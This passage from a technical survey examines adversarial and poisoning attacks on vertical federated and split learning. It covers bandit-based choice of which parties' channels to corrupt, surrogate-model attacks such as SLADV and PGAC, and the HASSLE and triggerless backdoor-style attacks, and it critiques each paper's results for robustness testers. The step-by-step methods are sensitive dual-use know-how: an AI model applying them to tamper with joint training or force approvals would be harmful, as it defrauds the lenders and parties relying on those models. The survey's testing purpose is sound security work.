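The two versions also report different results for frogs. The later version gives an average of 0.91% over ten embeddings, although the attacker held 30% of the features, while the earlier version gives the best of ten, 63.7%. Reporting the best instead of the average explains part of the gap, but the best of ten can't be more than ten times the average, so it was at most 9.1% in the later experiment. Poisoning and the search settings may each explain some of the rest. The earlier version used momentum and a step size of 0.1, while the later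 one lists a step size of 0.01 and describes no momentum. A tester should tune the step size before concluding that a model resists the attack.

More queries can also make a reusable embedding worse. On BANK, the earlier version's success rate reached about 91% with 300 queries, then fell to about 80% as the number grew. Qiu and colleagues suspect overfitting, where the embedding fits the collected records more closely but works less well on new ones. They advise the attacker to check the success rate at intervals and stop when it peaks. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed around 2,100 queries to pass 80% and declined slightly after 2,700. A tester can do the same by keeping some records out of the search and plotting the success rate on them against the number of queries.

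### Why querying is harder than on a public interface

An attacker who queries an ordinary online classifier controls the whole input and can submit as many inputs as the service accepts. In VFL, each query must refer to a record that all the parties hold, so A can't invent an applicant, because B would have no features to contribute. The other parties must supply their embeddings for every query, unless the server stores them. These parties can also count the requests, and 2,000 predictions for one loan applicant would be easy to notice.

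Controlling only some of the features increases the number of queries an attacker needs. Attacks on undivided image classifiers can search for the most influential pixels, and some succeed by changing just one, but a party in VFL can search only its own features. Qiu and colleagues point out in the earlier version that if these features have little influence, the party may need extra queries to strengthen their effect, or may fail.

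Yao and colleagues rely on the allowance for retries after lost transmissions, which has to cover 2,000 queries per record. Qiu and colleagues instead spread the queries over other people's records and reuse the resulting embedding. In the case of a lender, A needs 600 queries in total to prepare one embedding that turns rejections into approvals, and can then use it for any number of applicants. With ten classes, preparing an embedding for each of the 90 pairs of source and target classes would take 54,000 queries, as many as Yao and colleagues' full budget for 27 records.

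Spreading the queries across records also makes them less conspicuous. If A collected 300 records and used a different one for each of its 300 steps, it would need only two queries per record. Both queries in a step have to use the same record, because two applicants' scores might differ by 0.5, which would hide the difference of 0.02 that A is trying to measure. A system that computes only one prediction per record would therefore block the search as designed, but a system that allows two would not.

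The replay attack avoids the problem because preparing it requires no altered queries. A only has to record the posteriors it receives in normal operation. Qiu and colleagues suggest in the earlier version that an attacker with several prepared embeddings could choose among them by testing them in the final round of training, when the parties are processing the records anyway. A limit on predictions after deployment wouldn't prevent this testing.

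## Choosing which parties to corrupt

Yao and colleagues assume an outside attacker that can tamper with the channels of at most *C* of the *M* parties, so it has to choose its targets. It doesn't know which parties matter most, but it can switch channels between rounds and learn from the results.

In the credit model, the smallest change that gets the applicant approved is 0.292 for each of A's features but only 0.190 for each of B's. A tester who tried only A with a budget of 0.2 would therefore wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

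### The inner and outer problems

In each round, the attacker picks a set of parties and attacks a batch of samples through their channels. The inner problem is to craft perturbations for the chosen set, which the attacker solves with the NES search described earlier. The outer problem is to pick each round's set to maximize the expected success rate summed over all *T* rounds.

The limit on each entry's change, β(*ub* − *lb*), depends on which parties the attacker corrupts, because Yao and colleagues define *ub* and *lb* as the largest and smallest entries across all the corrupted embeddings. Suppose β is 0.3 and one party's entries run from 0 to 1. If the attacker corrupts that party alone, it can move each entry by 0.3. If it also corrupts a party whose entries run from 0 to 10, it can move every entry of both by 3. Attacks on some sets of parties may therefore do well only because their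 limit is looser, so a tester who wants to compare parties should give each one its own limit.

### Why this is a bandit problem

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts. A player pulls one arm per round and sees only that arm's payout, or reward. The player has to balance trying arms to learn about them against pulling the one that has paid best so far.

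Here each possible set of parties is an arm, and the reward is the attack success rate on that round's batch, between 0 and 1. The number of arms is

*N* = *M*! / (*C*! (*M* − *C*)!).

Each arm is one possible set of parties to corrupt. There are 21 arms with 7 parties and 2 corrupted, 560 (16 × 15 × 14 / 6) with 16 parties and 3 corrupted, and 3,276 with 28 parties and 3 corrupted.

An attacker could instead test the parties one at a time and corrupt the strongest. This works in the credit model, where the parties' contributions add up, but it can fail with other top models. Suppose two parties each send the same estimate of an applicant's income and the top model uses the smaller one. Raising either estimate alone changes nothing, but raising both may get the applicant approved. The bandit can find such a pair because it treats every pair as a separate arm, though this also means the attacker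 learns nothing about parties 1 and 3 from testing parties 1 and 2.

The usual measure of a bandit strategy is its expected regret, the reward it loses by not pulling the best arm every time:

E[*R*(*T*)] = Σₖ E[*n*ₖ(*T*)] Δₖ,

where *n*ₖ(*T*) is the number of times the attacker pulls arm *k* in *T* rounds and Δₖ is the gap between the best arm's average reward and that of arm *k*. If the best pair succeeds 60% of the time and the attacker spends 20 rounds on a pair that succeeds 45% of the time, those rounds add 20 × 0.15 = 3 to the regret.

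### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a standard strategy for bandits. For each arm, the attacker stores the average reward so far and the number of pulls, *n*. In every round, it draws a random number for each arm from a bell curve centred on that average, with variance 1/(*n* + 1), and pulls the arm with the highest number. An arm with few pulls has a wide curve, so it sometimes gets the highest number despite a low average. The curve narrows as the arm is pulled more, so the attacker pulls arms with low averages less often over time.

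The curves narrow slowly, and their standard deviation is still 0.18 after 30 pulls. But if a set succeeds on about half of all samples and each batch has 128 samples, its average success rate over 30 batches is accurate to about 0.008. Plain Thompson sampling therefore keeps trying sets that the results have already shown to be poor.

### Keeping only competitive sets

Yao and colleagues' variant, Thompson sampling with the empirical maximum reward (E-TS), stops trying arms that seem unable to catch up. They call an arm competitive if its expected maximum reward, averaged over the rounds, is at least the best arm's mean reward. The attacker knows neither quantity, so it estimates both:

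1. During a warm-up of *t*₀ rounds, it uses plain Thompson sampling on all the arms.
2. After each pull, it notes the highest reward that arm has given so far. The average of these notes is the arm's empirical maximum. Rewards of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50 give notes of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.60, which average 0.53.
3. In each round *t* after the warm-up, it finds the leader, which is the arm with the highest average reward among those it has pulled at least (*t* − 1)/*N* times. This condition keeps an arm with one lucky result from leading.
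4. It keeps the arms whose empirical maximum is at least the leader's average, and uses Thompson sampling to choose among them.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms* (Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of competitive arms. There, the player knows in advance an upper bound on one arm's expected reward given the reward from another, so pulling the best arm often enough can rule out others. An attacker on a VFL system has no such bounds, so E-TS uses each arm's own past rewards. This makes E-TS more practical, but the attacker has to try every arm before judging it.

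### Three rounds with invented rewards

Suppose three partners send embeddings to a lender, and the attacker can corrupt two partners at a time. The attacker has used six warm-up rounds, two on each pair of partners.

| Pair | Rewards | Average | Empirical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.55, 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

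In round 7, a pair needs at least 6/3 = 2 pulls to lead. All the pairs qualify, and (1, 3) leads with 0.50. Pair (2, 3) drops out because its empirical maximum is only 0.20. The attacker draws 0.71 for (1, 2) and 0.38 for (1, 3), so it attacks through parties 1 and 2. The reward of 0.40 lowers that pair's average to 0.43 and leaves its empirical maximum at 0.55.

In round 8, a leader needs at least 7/3 = 2.33 pulls. Only the pair 1 and 2 has that many, so it leads with 0.43 even though the pair 1 and 3 has a higher average. Both pairs remain candidates. The draw selects 1 and 3, and the reward is 0.70, which raises that pair's average and empirical maximum to 0.57.

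In round 9, both pairs have enough pulls, and parties 1 and 3 lead with an average of 0.57. The empirical maximum for parties 1 and 2 is 0.55, so the attacker drops that pair and corrupts parties 1 and 3. If the average for parties 1 and 3 later falls below 0.55, the attacker considers the other pair again.

Low scores in the warm-up can cause the attacker to rule out the best pair. If parties 1 and 3 had scored 0.40 and 0.42 in the warm-up, their empirical maximum would have been 0.41, below the leading pair's 0.45. The attacker would have stopped using them, so their estimate could not have improved. The attacker also rules out any set it never tries in the warm-up, because that set's empirical maximum stays at zero.

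### The regret bound

Yao and colleagues claim that the expected regret of E-TS is at most

(*N* − *D*) · O(1) + *D* · O(log *T*),

where *N* is the number of possible sets, *D* is the number of competitive ones and *T* is the number of rounds. The regret from each non-competitive set stays below some constant however long the attack lasts. The regret from each competitive set can keep growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which merely doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. For plain Thompson sampling, Yao and colleagues give *N* · O(log *T*). If 10 of 560 sets are competitive, E-TS cuts the number of sets whose regret can keep growing from 560 to 10.

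The bound assumes that repeated pulls of an arm give independent rewards between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution, and that the attacker pulls every arm at least twice in the warm-up. The first assumption fails if the parties retrain the model, if the mix of applicants changes, or if a defender reacts to the attack. The attacker's old averages would then be misleading.

The value of *D* depends partly on noise, since a set with erratic results has a higher maximum. Over 100 pulls, a set's empirical maximum should be about two standard deviations above its average. For a set that succeeds half the time, that gap is roughly 26 percentage points with batches of 16 samples and 5 points with batches of 512. Small batches therefore make more sets competitive and reduce the advantage over plain Thompson sampling.

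The constants are also large. One term in the proof allows 4*N*/Δ² pulls of a single non-competitive set, which comes to 8,400 pulls for 21 sets and a gap of 0.1. A realistic attack has only a few hundred rounds. The proof is also incomplete. To show that the attacker rarely neglects the best set, it uses an inequality that requires δ to be less than 1, but the printed formula always makes δ greater than 2(*N* − 1). The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the bound.

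### The experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets. The number of possible pairs in the table follows from the number of parties.

| Dataset | How the parties divide it | Parties | Possible pairs | Samples per round | Warm-up rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Customer and payment data, equal shares | 6 or 7 | 15 or 21 | 32 | 50 |
| Real-Sim | 20,958 features, equal shares | 10 | 45 | 512 | 50 |
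| FashionMNIST | Images of clothing, cut into strips | 7 | 21 | 128 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, cut into strips | 8 | 28 | 32 | 80 |
| Caltech-7 | One type of image feature each | 6 | 15 | 16 | 80 |
| IMDB | Some sentences of each film review | 6 | 15 | 64 | 40 |

For Credit, the main text gives six parties and the appendix seven. The researchers compared E-TS with plain Thompson sampling, a new random set of parties every round, a random set fixed at the start, and the best fixed set. They repeated each experiment ten times.

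E-TS had success rates of 38% to 99% in targeted attacks and 41% to 99% in untargeted ones. On every dataset, the best set of channels did significantly better than the others. Picking a new random set each round gave a steady but lower rate, because it made no use of earlier results. Plain Thompson sampling and E-TS both approached the rate of the best fixed set, and E-TS did so sooner. The ability to switch channels therefore helped the attacker find the best set, but the resulting attack was no stronger than using that set from the start.

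In a targeted attack on FashionMNIST with two corrupted parties and β = 0.15, E-TS first narrowed its choice to a single suboptimal pair but later dropped it. After 140 rounds, it consistently chose parties 1 and 7, while plain Thompson sampling was still trying different pairs. If the researchers numbered the strips in order, these two parties held opposite edges of the image, and a tester who assumed that the middle matters most would have picked the wrong parties.

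Those 140 rounds used 17,920 samples and, at 2,000 queries per sample, allowed up to 35.8 million queries. Liu and Jiang consider attacks that query the server impractical for real VFL systems, and searching for the best set of parties multiplies the queries. On Caltech-7, the warm-up alone needs 1,280 samples, while the whole dataset, including the training data, has only 1,474. The attacker must have seen many of the same records repeatedly, which is easier than attacking new ones each time.

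The length of the warm-up strongly affects how well E-TS works. On FashionMNIST, E-TS settled on an inferior pair after a warm-up of 20 rounds, and a warm-up of 200 or more removed much of its advantage over plain Thompson sampling. Based on simulations with 100 and 500 arms, Yao and colleagues recommend between 2*N* and 5*N* rounds for *N* arms. Their own 50-round warm-up for Real-Sim was shorter than this if the attacker corrupted two parties, since there are 45 possible pairs and 2*N* would be 90 rounds.

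They also ran the attack on FashionMNIST with 16 and 28 parties, which gave between 120 and 3,276 possible sets. E-TS beat random choice and plain Thompson sampling, and its lead over plain Thompson sampling grew with the number of sets. If these runs kept the default warm-up of 80 rounds, the attacker tried at most 80 of the 3,276 sets before narrowing its search, so it probably found a good set rather than the best one. For 11,440 and 12,870 sets, the researchers lacked the computing time to attack a model, so they drew the rewards from bell curves instead. E-TS again found good sets faster, but the simulated rewards don't show how much the sets differ in a real system.

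The attack succeeded more often with more corrupted parties, more queries, or a larger perturbation budget, though increasing the budget helped only up to about β = 0.3. In a separate test on Real-Sim, with the same number of corrupted channels, the attacker needed more queries per sample to reach a 50% success rate with ten parties than with seven. Yao and colleagues attribute this to each party holding fewer features.

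### Testing more than one party

Testing one arbitrary party or pair can seriously understate the risk. Testers can often avoid this without a bandit algorithm. If 2 of 7 parties are corrupted, for example, they can attack the same 100 records through each of the 21 possible pairs and compare the results.

When there are hundreds of sets to test, the tester can use exact gradients to shorten the list. A single training-style exchange gives the gradient of the loss at every party's embedding. For a small budget ε, an attack through one party could lower the loss by up to roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values in that party's gradient. The tester can add up these estimates for each set and rank the sets by their totals. This ranking would miss pairs that matter only together, like the two income estimates, so the tester should also try some sets that rank low.

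The highest success rate among many sets is partly due to luck. If all 21 pairs had a true rate of 50% and the tester attacked a different 100 records through each, the best pair would still score about 59% on average. The tester should attack fresh records through the best set and report the success rate on those records.

The best set of parties to corrupt can also differ between records. Suppose corrupting one pair flips the decisions for 40 of 100 applicants, and corrupting another flips 35, including 15 that the first pair couldn't flip. An attacker who must use one pair for the whole batch, like the one Yao and colleagues describe, can flip 40 decisions. An attacker who can choose between the pairs for each applicant can flip 55.

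## Attacks that use a stand-in for the missing layers

An attacker that gets no gradients from the other parties and can't make hundreds of queries can train a substitute for the layers it doesn't hold. It runs a white-box attack on the substitute, where it can compute every gradient, and submits the altered input to the real system. This works only if the input transfers, meaning it also fools the real model.

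*Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls the substitute model the "surrogate" and the real model the "target". In the setting it studies, the attacker doesn't query the target while crafting the input. The target's owner therefore sees no unusual requests, but the attacker can't tell whether the input will work.

A surrogate can work without being an exact copy. Suppose an intruder can edit party A's records in the credit model but doesn't know A's weights, 0.8 and −0.5. The intruder's surrogate has weights 0.4 and −0.9. FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, so with a budget of 0.3 it changes the features to (0.8, 0.3), as it would with the real weights, and B lends. If the surrogate's second weight were 0.2, FGSM would raise both features, to (0.8, 0.9). A's number would be only 0.19, and B would still reject the applicant.

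It is unclear whether surrogates that resist attacks themselves produce inputs that transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* suggests they do in its subtitle, "How Robust Models Become Better Attackers", but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no such link. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked ten across the range as surrogates, and used nine attacks to craft inputs on each. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and its success against the other models lay between −0.5 and 0.5, which, with only ten surrogates, is compatible with either no link or a moderate one.

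In horizontal federated learning, the attacker has a copy of the full model, which is an excellent surrogate. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a current or former client that crafts inputs on that copy and passes them to other clients. In split learning and vertical federated learning, each party has only part of the target model, so an attacker needs a stand-in for the rest.

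### A server that imitates the client's first layers

In SLADV, an attack by Fan and colleagues, the attacker is the server in a U-shaped split. It can work out that the clients are classifying images, but not what the classes are, and it has some unlabelled images of its own. Once the clients deploy the assembled model, for example in medical diagnosis, the attacker submits altered images, perhaps to obtain an insurance payment.

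During training, the server builds "shadow" input layers to replace the client's first layers. Write *F*₁ for the client's first layers, *F*₂ for the server's layers and *S* for the shadow layers. Each round runs as follows:

1. The client sends *o*₁ = *F*₁(*x*) for one of its images, *x*, and the round continues as usual until the server has to return a gradient for *o*₁.
2. The server runs the shadow layers on one of its own images, *x*′, and computes the distance ‖*S*(*x*′) − *o*₁‖.
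3. It adjusts the shadow layers to reduce this distance.
4. It computes the honest gradient for *o*₁, called *g*₁, and the gradient of the distance for *o*₁, called *g*₂. It sends the client *g*₁ + α*g*₂.

The last step pulls the client's layers towards the shadow layers, and the similarity weight α sets the strength of the pull. Suppose the client outputs a single number, *o*₁ = 0.8, and the shadow layers output 0.5. An honest server would send a gradient of −0.2, which would make the client raise *o*₁. The distance between the two outputs grows by 1 for each unit that *o*₁ rises, so with α = 1 the client instead receives a gradient of −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 and lowers *o*₁.

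The server can't train a replacement for the client's last layers, because it has no labels. It therefore has no class probability to raise or lower. It looks instead for a change δ that makes the middle layers' output point in a different direction, by minimising the cosine similarity between

*F*₂(*S*(*x*)) and *F*₂(*S*(*x* + δ)).

Fan and colleagues argue that the last layers of a network are close to linear, so a large enough shift in this output should raise the loss. The attack is untargeted because the server cannot aim for a particular class.

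### How much SLADV depends on tampering

In the experiments, ten clients trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 40,000 images. The server took its own images from one of four sources: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 images that the clients hadn't used, CIFAR-100 (100 other classes of small photographs) or TinyImageNet. With α = 1, the attack lowered accuracy by these percentage points:

| Server's images | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
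|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 14.1 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.5 |
| 256 | 27.9 | 29.4 | 30.3 | 25.2 |
| 1,024 | 29.2 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| 4,096 | 27.8 | 29.9 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| 8,192 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 34.3 | 33.2 |

A few hundred images are nearly as useful as several thousand, and they don't need to resemble the clients' data. House numbers work almost as well as images from CIFAR-10 itself. Fan and colleagues explain this by the fact that early layers respond to simple visual features that most images share. (Deeper client layers weaken the attack, and its strength varies between architectures.)

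The results for different weights show how much the attack depends on the altered gradients. The ranges cover the four sources, with 4,096 images from each.

| Weight α | Accuracy drop under attack (points) | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 to 15.2 | 80.4% to 81.5% |
| 0.1 | 21.3 to 26.5 | 78.9% to 80.3% |
| 1 | 27.8 to 35.2 | 78.0% to 78.5% |
| 100 | 29.5 to 41.6 | 75.3% to 77.3% |

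When α = 0, the server returns unaltered gradients and only observes, and the attack loses about three-fifths of its effect. SLADV therefore works mostly by manipulating training to make a later attack on inputs easier, and its main results don't apply to a system that the parties trained honestly.

The tampering also makes the model worse. With α = 0, the server's images can't affect the clients' model, so the spread of about one point in the first row is ordinary variation between runs. With α = 1, the model does two to three points worse, which is more than that variation, but clients probably wouldn't notice without an honestly trained model for comparison.

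Fan and colleagues compare SLADV with two older transfer attacks, VR and SSA, which train a complete surrogate on labelled CIFAR-10 images. With 1,024 images, accuracy falls by 19.2 points under VR, 20.9 under SSA and 31.4 under SLADV. With 4,096 images, the gap narrows, and the figures are 23.7, 25.4 and 29.9. VR and SSA don't need to interfere with training. When SLADV doesn't interfere either (α = 0), it lowers accuracy by only 12.6 points with 4,096 images, about half as much as they do, although it needs no labels. The comparison may also be uneven because VR and SSA ran with the settings from their original papers, which may limit pixel changes differently.

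### What the printed attack would do

SLADV uses its full perturbation budget of 0.3 in a single step. The usual L-infinity limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, with pixels scaled between 0 and 1. Fan and colleagues don't state their pixel scale, so the table converts 0.3 from three common scales.

| Pixel scale | Size of 0.3 in units of 1/255 | Compared with the customary limit |
|---|---|---|
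| 0 to 1 | 76.5 | 9.6 times |
| −1 to 1 | 38 | 4.8 times |
| Standardised (standard deviation about 0.25) | 19 | 2.4 times |

The budget is far above the customary limit on all three. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the budget is less than a third of the smallest possible change in a stored pixel and is unlikely to have caused these results. If they run from 0 to 1, even random changes of this size might greatly reduce the model's accuracy, and the paper reports no test with random noise.

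That test matters because the printed algorithm has a flaw. It starts with δ = 0, where the altered and original outputs are identical. Their cosine similarity is then 1, the highest possible value, so the gradient is zero. For example, if the original output is (1, 0), moving it to (1, 0.1) or (1, −0.1) lowers the similarity by the same amount, so the gradient points in neither direction. A single step therefore leaves the image unchanged. The code may have used a random start that the paper doesn't describe. If the code used only the gradient's sign, as FGSM does, tiny rounding errors could also have become full-sized changes in more or less random directions.

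The accompanying proof doesn't resolve this. It treats both outputs as unit vectors and then finds a direction in which their dot product falls at a steady rate. But when two unit vectors are equal, rotating one slightly doesn't change their dot product to first order.

The way the shadow layers are trained may also keep them from matching the client's layers. The server doesn't have the client's image, so step 2 compares outputs for two unrelated images. Suppose the client's layers output 0 for half of its images and 1 for the other half. Whatever image the server picks, the guess with the lowest average squared distance is 0.5. Shadow layers that fully minimized this distance would return the same output for every image and give the attack no gradient. Fan and colleagues prove that the shadow layers have the right gradients if they match the client's layers on every image, but they don't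 measure how closely the two match on the same image.

A tester who repeats the attack should therefore add a random start and take several steps, keeping the perturbation within 8/255. Comparing the results with those from random noise under the same limit, and from shadow layers with untrained weights, would show how much the surrogate contributes.

### A top model learned from other images

A passive party already has a trained bottom model, so it only needs a substitute for the top model. In the attack from *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, the party trains this substitute on records with true labels. It prepares the noise for its features and bottom model offline, before any prediction it wants to alter.

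Liu and Jiang designed their attack, PGAC, for a party that has no labels from the training data, can't query the server, and never sees the other parties' inputs. PGAC uses the gradients that the server returned during training, along with labelled images from another source, such as sketches when the joint model classifies photographs. These images must cover every class in the joint model and may include other classes. The attacker must know that its target class is in both sets, but doesn't have to know which other classes are.

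To build the surrogate, the attacker takes these steps:

1. It cuts each outside image in the way the parties divide theirs, and runs its own portion through its bottom model.
2. It trains a new top model to predict the outside image's label from the embedding. The new model expects embeddings from two parties, so the attacker supplies the same one twice.
3. It trains another network to tell embeddings of outside images from those of its own training images, and adjusts the bottom model to make them hard to tell apart. What the surrogate learns from sketches should then carry over to photographs. Classes that the surrogate rarely predicts for the training images get less weight, because they probably don't occur there.
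4. It has the surrogate label the training images and trains it on these labels too. At the same time, it pushes the surrogate's gradients towards those that the server returned for the same images.

The gradients in step 4 are the attacker's only direct evidence about the real top model.

The attacker also needs substitutes for the other party's inputs. It uses Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that most affect a prediction, to emphasise those regions in the outside images. It applies ten masking thresholds and five levels of scaling to each image, producing 50 shadow inputs. The attacker then searches for a change to its own input that produces the target class when paired with these shadow inputs, using the same objective as in the search for dominating inputs.

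Liu and Jiang tested PGAC on three image collections that span several styles or sources. Each party held half of every image. Fidelity is the share of test samples for which the surrogate and the real model predict the same label. In the "real data" benchmark, the attacker has labelled training images and the other party's real test inputs.

| Dataset | Classes in the joint model | ASR with real data | ASR of PGAC | Fidelity of PGAC |
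|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 10 | 99.85% | 95.60% | 91.84% |
| ImageNet-Caltech | 84 | 97.73% | 93.83% | 87.81% |
| DomainNet | 40 | 92.85% | 89.44% | 83.78% |

PGAC comes within about four percentage points of the benchmark, so real training data seems to add little. Three standard transfer attacks on ready-made image models scored between 50% and 61%. Qiu and colleagues' attack scored 62% to 68%, but Liu and Jiang gave it the outside images instead of the labelled training data it was designed for.

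The attack's success depends on more than the surrogate's fidelity, or agreement with the real model. With all three of its main components removed, PGAC had a fidelity of 42% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 53% on Office-31. Better embeddings and the transfer between image sources raised fidelity to 92% and ASR to 84%. Adding the shadow inputs raised ASR to 96% without changing fidelity, so a tester who measures only fidelity would miss this gain. None of these comparisons removes the gradient matching alone, so its contribution is unknown.

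The attacker has a fairly large amount of outside data, by default 100 labelled images per class. Office-31 has 4,652 images in 31 classes from three sources, an average of 50 per class from each source, so the default set can't consist entirely of different images from one source. Liu and Jiang describe 120 images per class as far fewer than the VFL dataset, but 120 for each of 31 classes is 3,720 images, while ten classes from one source have about 500. With 20 images per class, the ASR was still 85.31%.

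Two further details affect how to read the success rates. The perturbation budget is 15, presumably on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, which is nearly twice the usual 8. In the printed formula for the ASR, the altered input goes through the bottom model as adjusted in step 3 rather than the one from joint training, so the attacker has changed both its input and its model. Running unaltered images through the adjusted model would show how much changing the model achieves by itself.

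### Labels from the first predictions

PGAC depends on finding public images of the right kind of object, and a party that holds payment records has no obvious equivalent. The label-only attacker that Tan and colleagues study gets its labels from the system under attack by submitting some records unaltered before it alters the rest.

The attacker chooses which records to submit honestly:

1. It sorts its unlabelled records into as many clusters as there are classes. Any labels it already has guide the sorting.
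2. From each cluster, it picks the records that make its selection most like the full set. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of records have the same distribution.
3. It submits these records unaltered and stores the returned labels.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 until the discrepancy stops falling or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
5. It attaches a small new network to its trained bottom model and trains the combination to predict the returned labels.

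For each remaining record, the attacker runs up to 50 steps of PGD on this surrogate to raise the probability of the target class. A second term in the loss keeps the input from looking abnormal to a detector. The selection needed 900 to 1,100 records out of 10,000 on three tests, and 60 out of 554 on a fourth. These add no queries, because the parties would have made those predictions anyway.

The surrogate receives only the attacker's features, so its probability of approval can estimate the dominated share, which is the share of B's inputs that lead to approval. Suppose A trains an accurate surrogate for the credit model from many returned labels, and B's features are independent and evenly spread, as in the earlier example. When A's number is 0.10, B lends to 50% of applicants, so the surrogate gives a probability of 50%. The probability rises to 84% at 0.48 and 98% at 0.80. If A stopped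 as soon as the surrogate predicted approval, just above 0.10, B would still reject our applicant, whose number has to reach 0.48. The attacker should therefore keep raising the surrogate's confidence after its prediction flips.

Tan and colleagues tested two-party systems in which the active party ran a detector:

| Dataset | Already in the target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| TabMNIST (digits as rows of numbers) | 9.80% | 38.84% |
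| TabFMNIST (clothing as rows of numbers) | 10.00% | 89.87% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 network | 10.00% | 89.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 network | 10.00% | 90.28% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 10.00% | 90.39% |
| CIFAR-100 (target among the top five classes) | 5.00% | 40.77% |
| TREC (questions) | 16.90% | 90.97% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.00% | 96.05% |

These rates understate how often the attack succeeded on altered records, because they also count records that the attacker submitted unaltered. On TabFMNIST, 900 of the 10,000 records were unaltered. If a tenth of those were assigned to the target class anyway, the attack succeeded on about 8,900 of the other 9,100, or 98%. The same calculation gives about 99% for CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

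The selection procedure assumes that the attacker has all the records in advance and decides which ones come first. In a real system, the attacker would usually have to use whatever records arrive. In the test closest to this situation, it submitted the same number of randomly chosen records. Success fell from 89.87% to 67.48% on TabFMNIST and from 90.97% to 64.25% on TREC, but only to about 82% on CIFAR-10 with either network.

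The best number of honest records is also less certain than Tan and colleagues suggest. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, success was 90.28% with 1,000 honest records and 83.28% with 1,150. They attribute the drop to having fewer records left to attack, but 150 fewer records can account for only about 1.4 of the 7 percentage points. The rest must come from something else, possibly variation between training runs.

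To measure what the optimisation adds, Tan and colleagues replaced it with a form of replay, in which the attacker submits its own features from records that have already received the target label. Replay succeeded 36% of the time on TabFMNIST, 41% and 60% on CIFAR-10, and 73% on TREC. Using the surrogate therefore raised the success rate by between 18 and 54 percentage points.

The attacker's default perturbation limit was generous. It was the distance between opposite corners of the box containing all the embeddings from the honest phase, and no two of those embeddings can be further apart. With a tenth of this limit, the attack's success rate was still 66.82% on TabFMNIST and hardly changed on CIFAR-10.

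### Attacks that do without a surrogate

Some recent attacks have the same aim as PGAC but don't imitate the top model. The attacker in *HASSLE* gets its direction from the training gradients, and the attacker in *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds an embedding from the ones it produced during training.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Surrogate | Interferes with training |
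|---|---|---|---|
| SLADV | The middle layers and unlabelled images | Yes | Yes, in its main results |
| PGAC | Training gradients and labelled images from another source | Yes | No |
| VTarbel | Returned labels for about a tenth of the records | Yes | No |
| HASSLE | Training gradients and the ID of one record in the target class | No | Yes |
| Triggerless attack | Saved embeddings and one labelled record per class | No | No |

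In *HASSLE*, the attacker first trains its bottom model on its own unlabelled data, so that the top model will rely on it more. Once joint training begins, it compares the gradients it receives with the gradient for its one known record. Records with the same label tend to get gradients that point the same way, which tells the attacker which other records belong to the target class. For these records, it stops sending the true embedding and sends a single adversarial one, *h*, in its place. The server returns a gradient for *h* each time, and the attacker updates

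*h* ← *h* − (average gradient returned for *h* in the batch),

then scales *h* down if it has grown longer than a typical embedding. At prediction time, it submits *h* for any record it wants to move into the target class.

For a record in the target class, the returned gradient is exactly the *g*ₐ that a targeted whitebox attack needs. But the other parties' embeddings for these records also come from the target class, so *h* is never trained against embeddings from other classes. The paper acknowledges this and says that the attack relies mainly on poisoning, because the top model learns to associate *h* with the target.

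The same experiments include two attacks that leave training alone. One simply replays the embedding of a record known to be in the target class. The other, LR-BA, trains a surrogate top model on four labelled records per class and optimises an embedding against it. These are the success rates with two parties:

| Dataset | Replay | LR-BA | HASSLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.9% | 78.4% | 99.8% |
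| CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 0.6% | 85.0% |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | 74.4% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | 14.6% | 59.2% | Over 99% |
| Income (census data) | 6.1% | 5.6% | 100% |

On CIFAR-100, optimising against the surrogate worked far less well than replaying a copy of a genuine embedding. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of imitating the top model on a hard dataset. The search method probably contributed too, since it took 10,000 large steps and could move far from any embedding on which the surrogate was accurate. A low success rate for a surrogate attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and testers should always run a replay attack as well.

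The triggerless attack resembles replay. Liu, Lou and colleagues call it a backdoor, but this report counts it as a prediction-time attack because the attacker follows the protocol throughout training and only saves its embeddings. The attacker groups the saved embeddings into clusters and uses one labelled record per class to match the clusters to classes. It then multiplies the centre of the target cluster by an amplification factor, adds a little random noise so that it doesn't send the same vector every time, and submits the result.

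The amplification compensates for the other parties' influence. Suppose A's average number for approved applicants in the credit model is 0.27. If A sends 0.27, our applicant is still rejected, but if A doubles it to 0.54, the applicant is approved. Liu and colleagues recommend a factor slightly above the number of honest passive parties per attacker. With three honest parties and one attacker, the attack's success mostly levelled off at a factor of about 3 and usually fell beyond 6.

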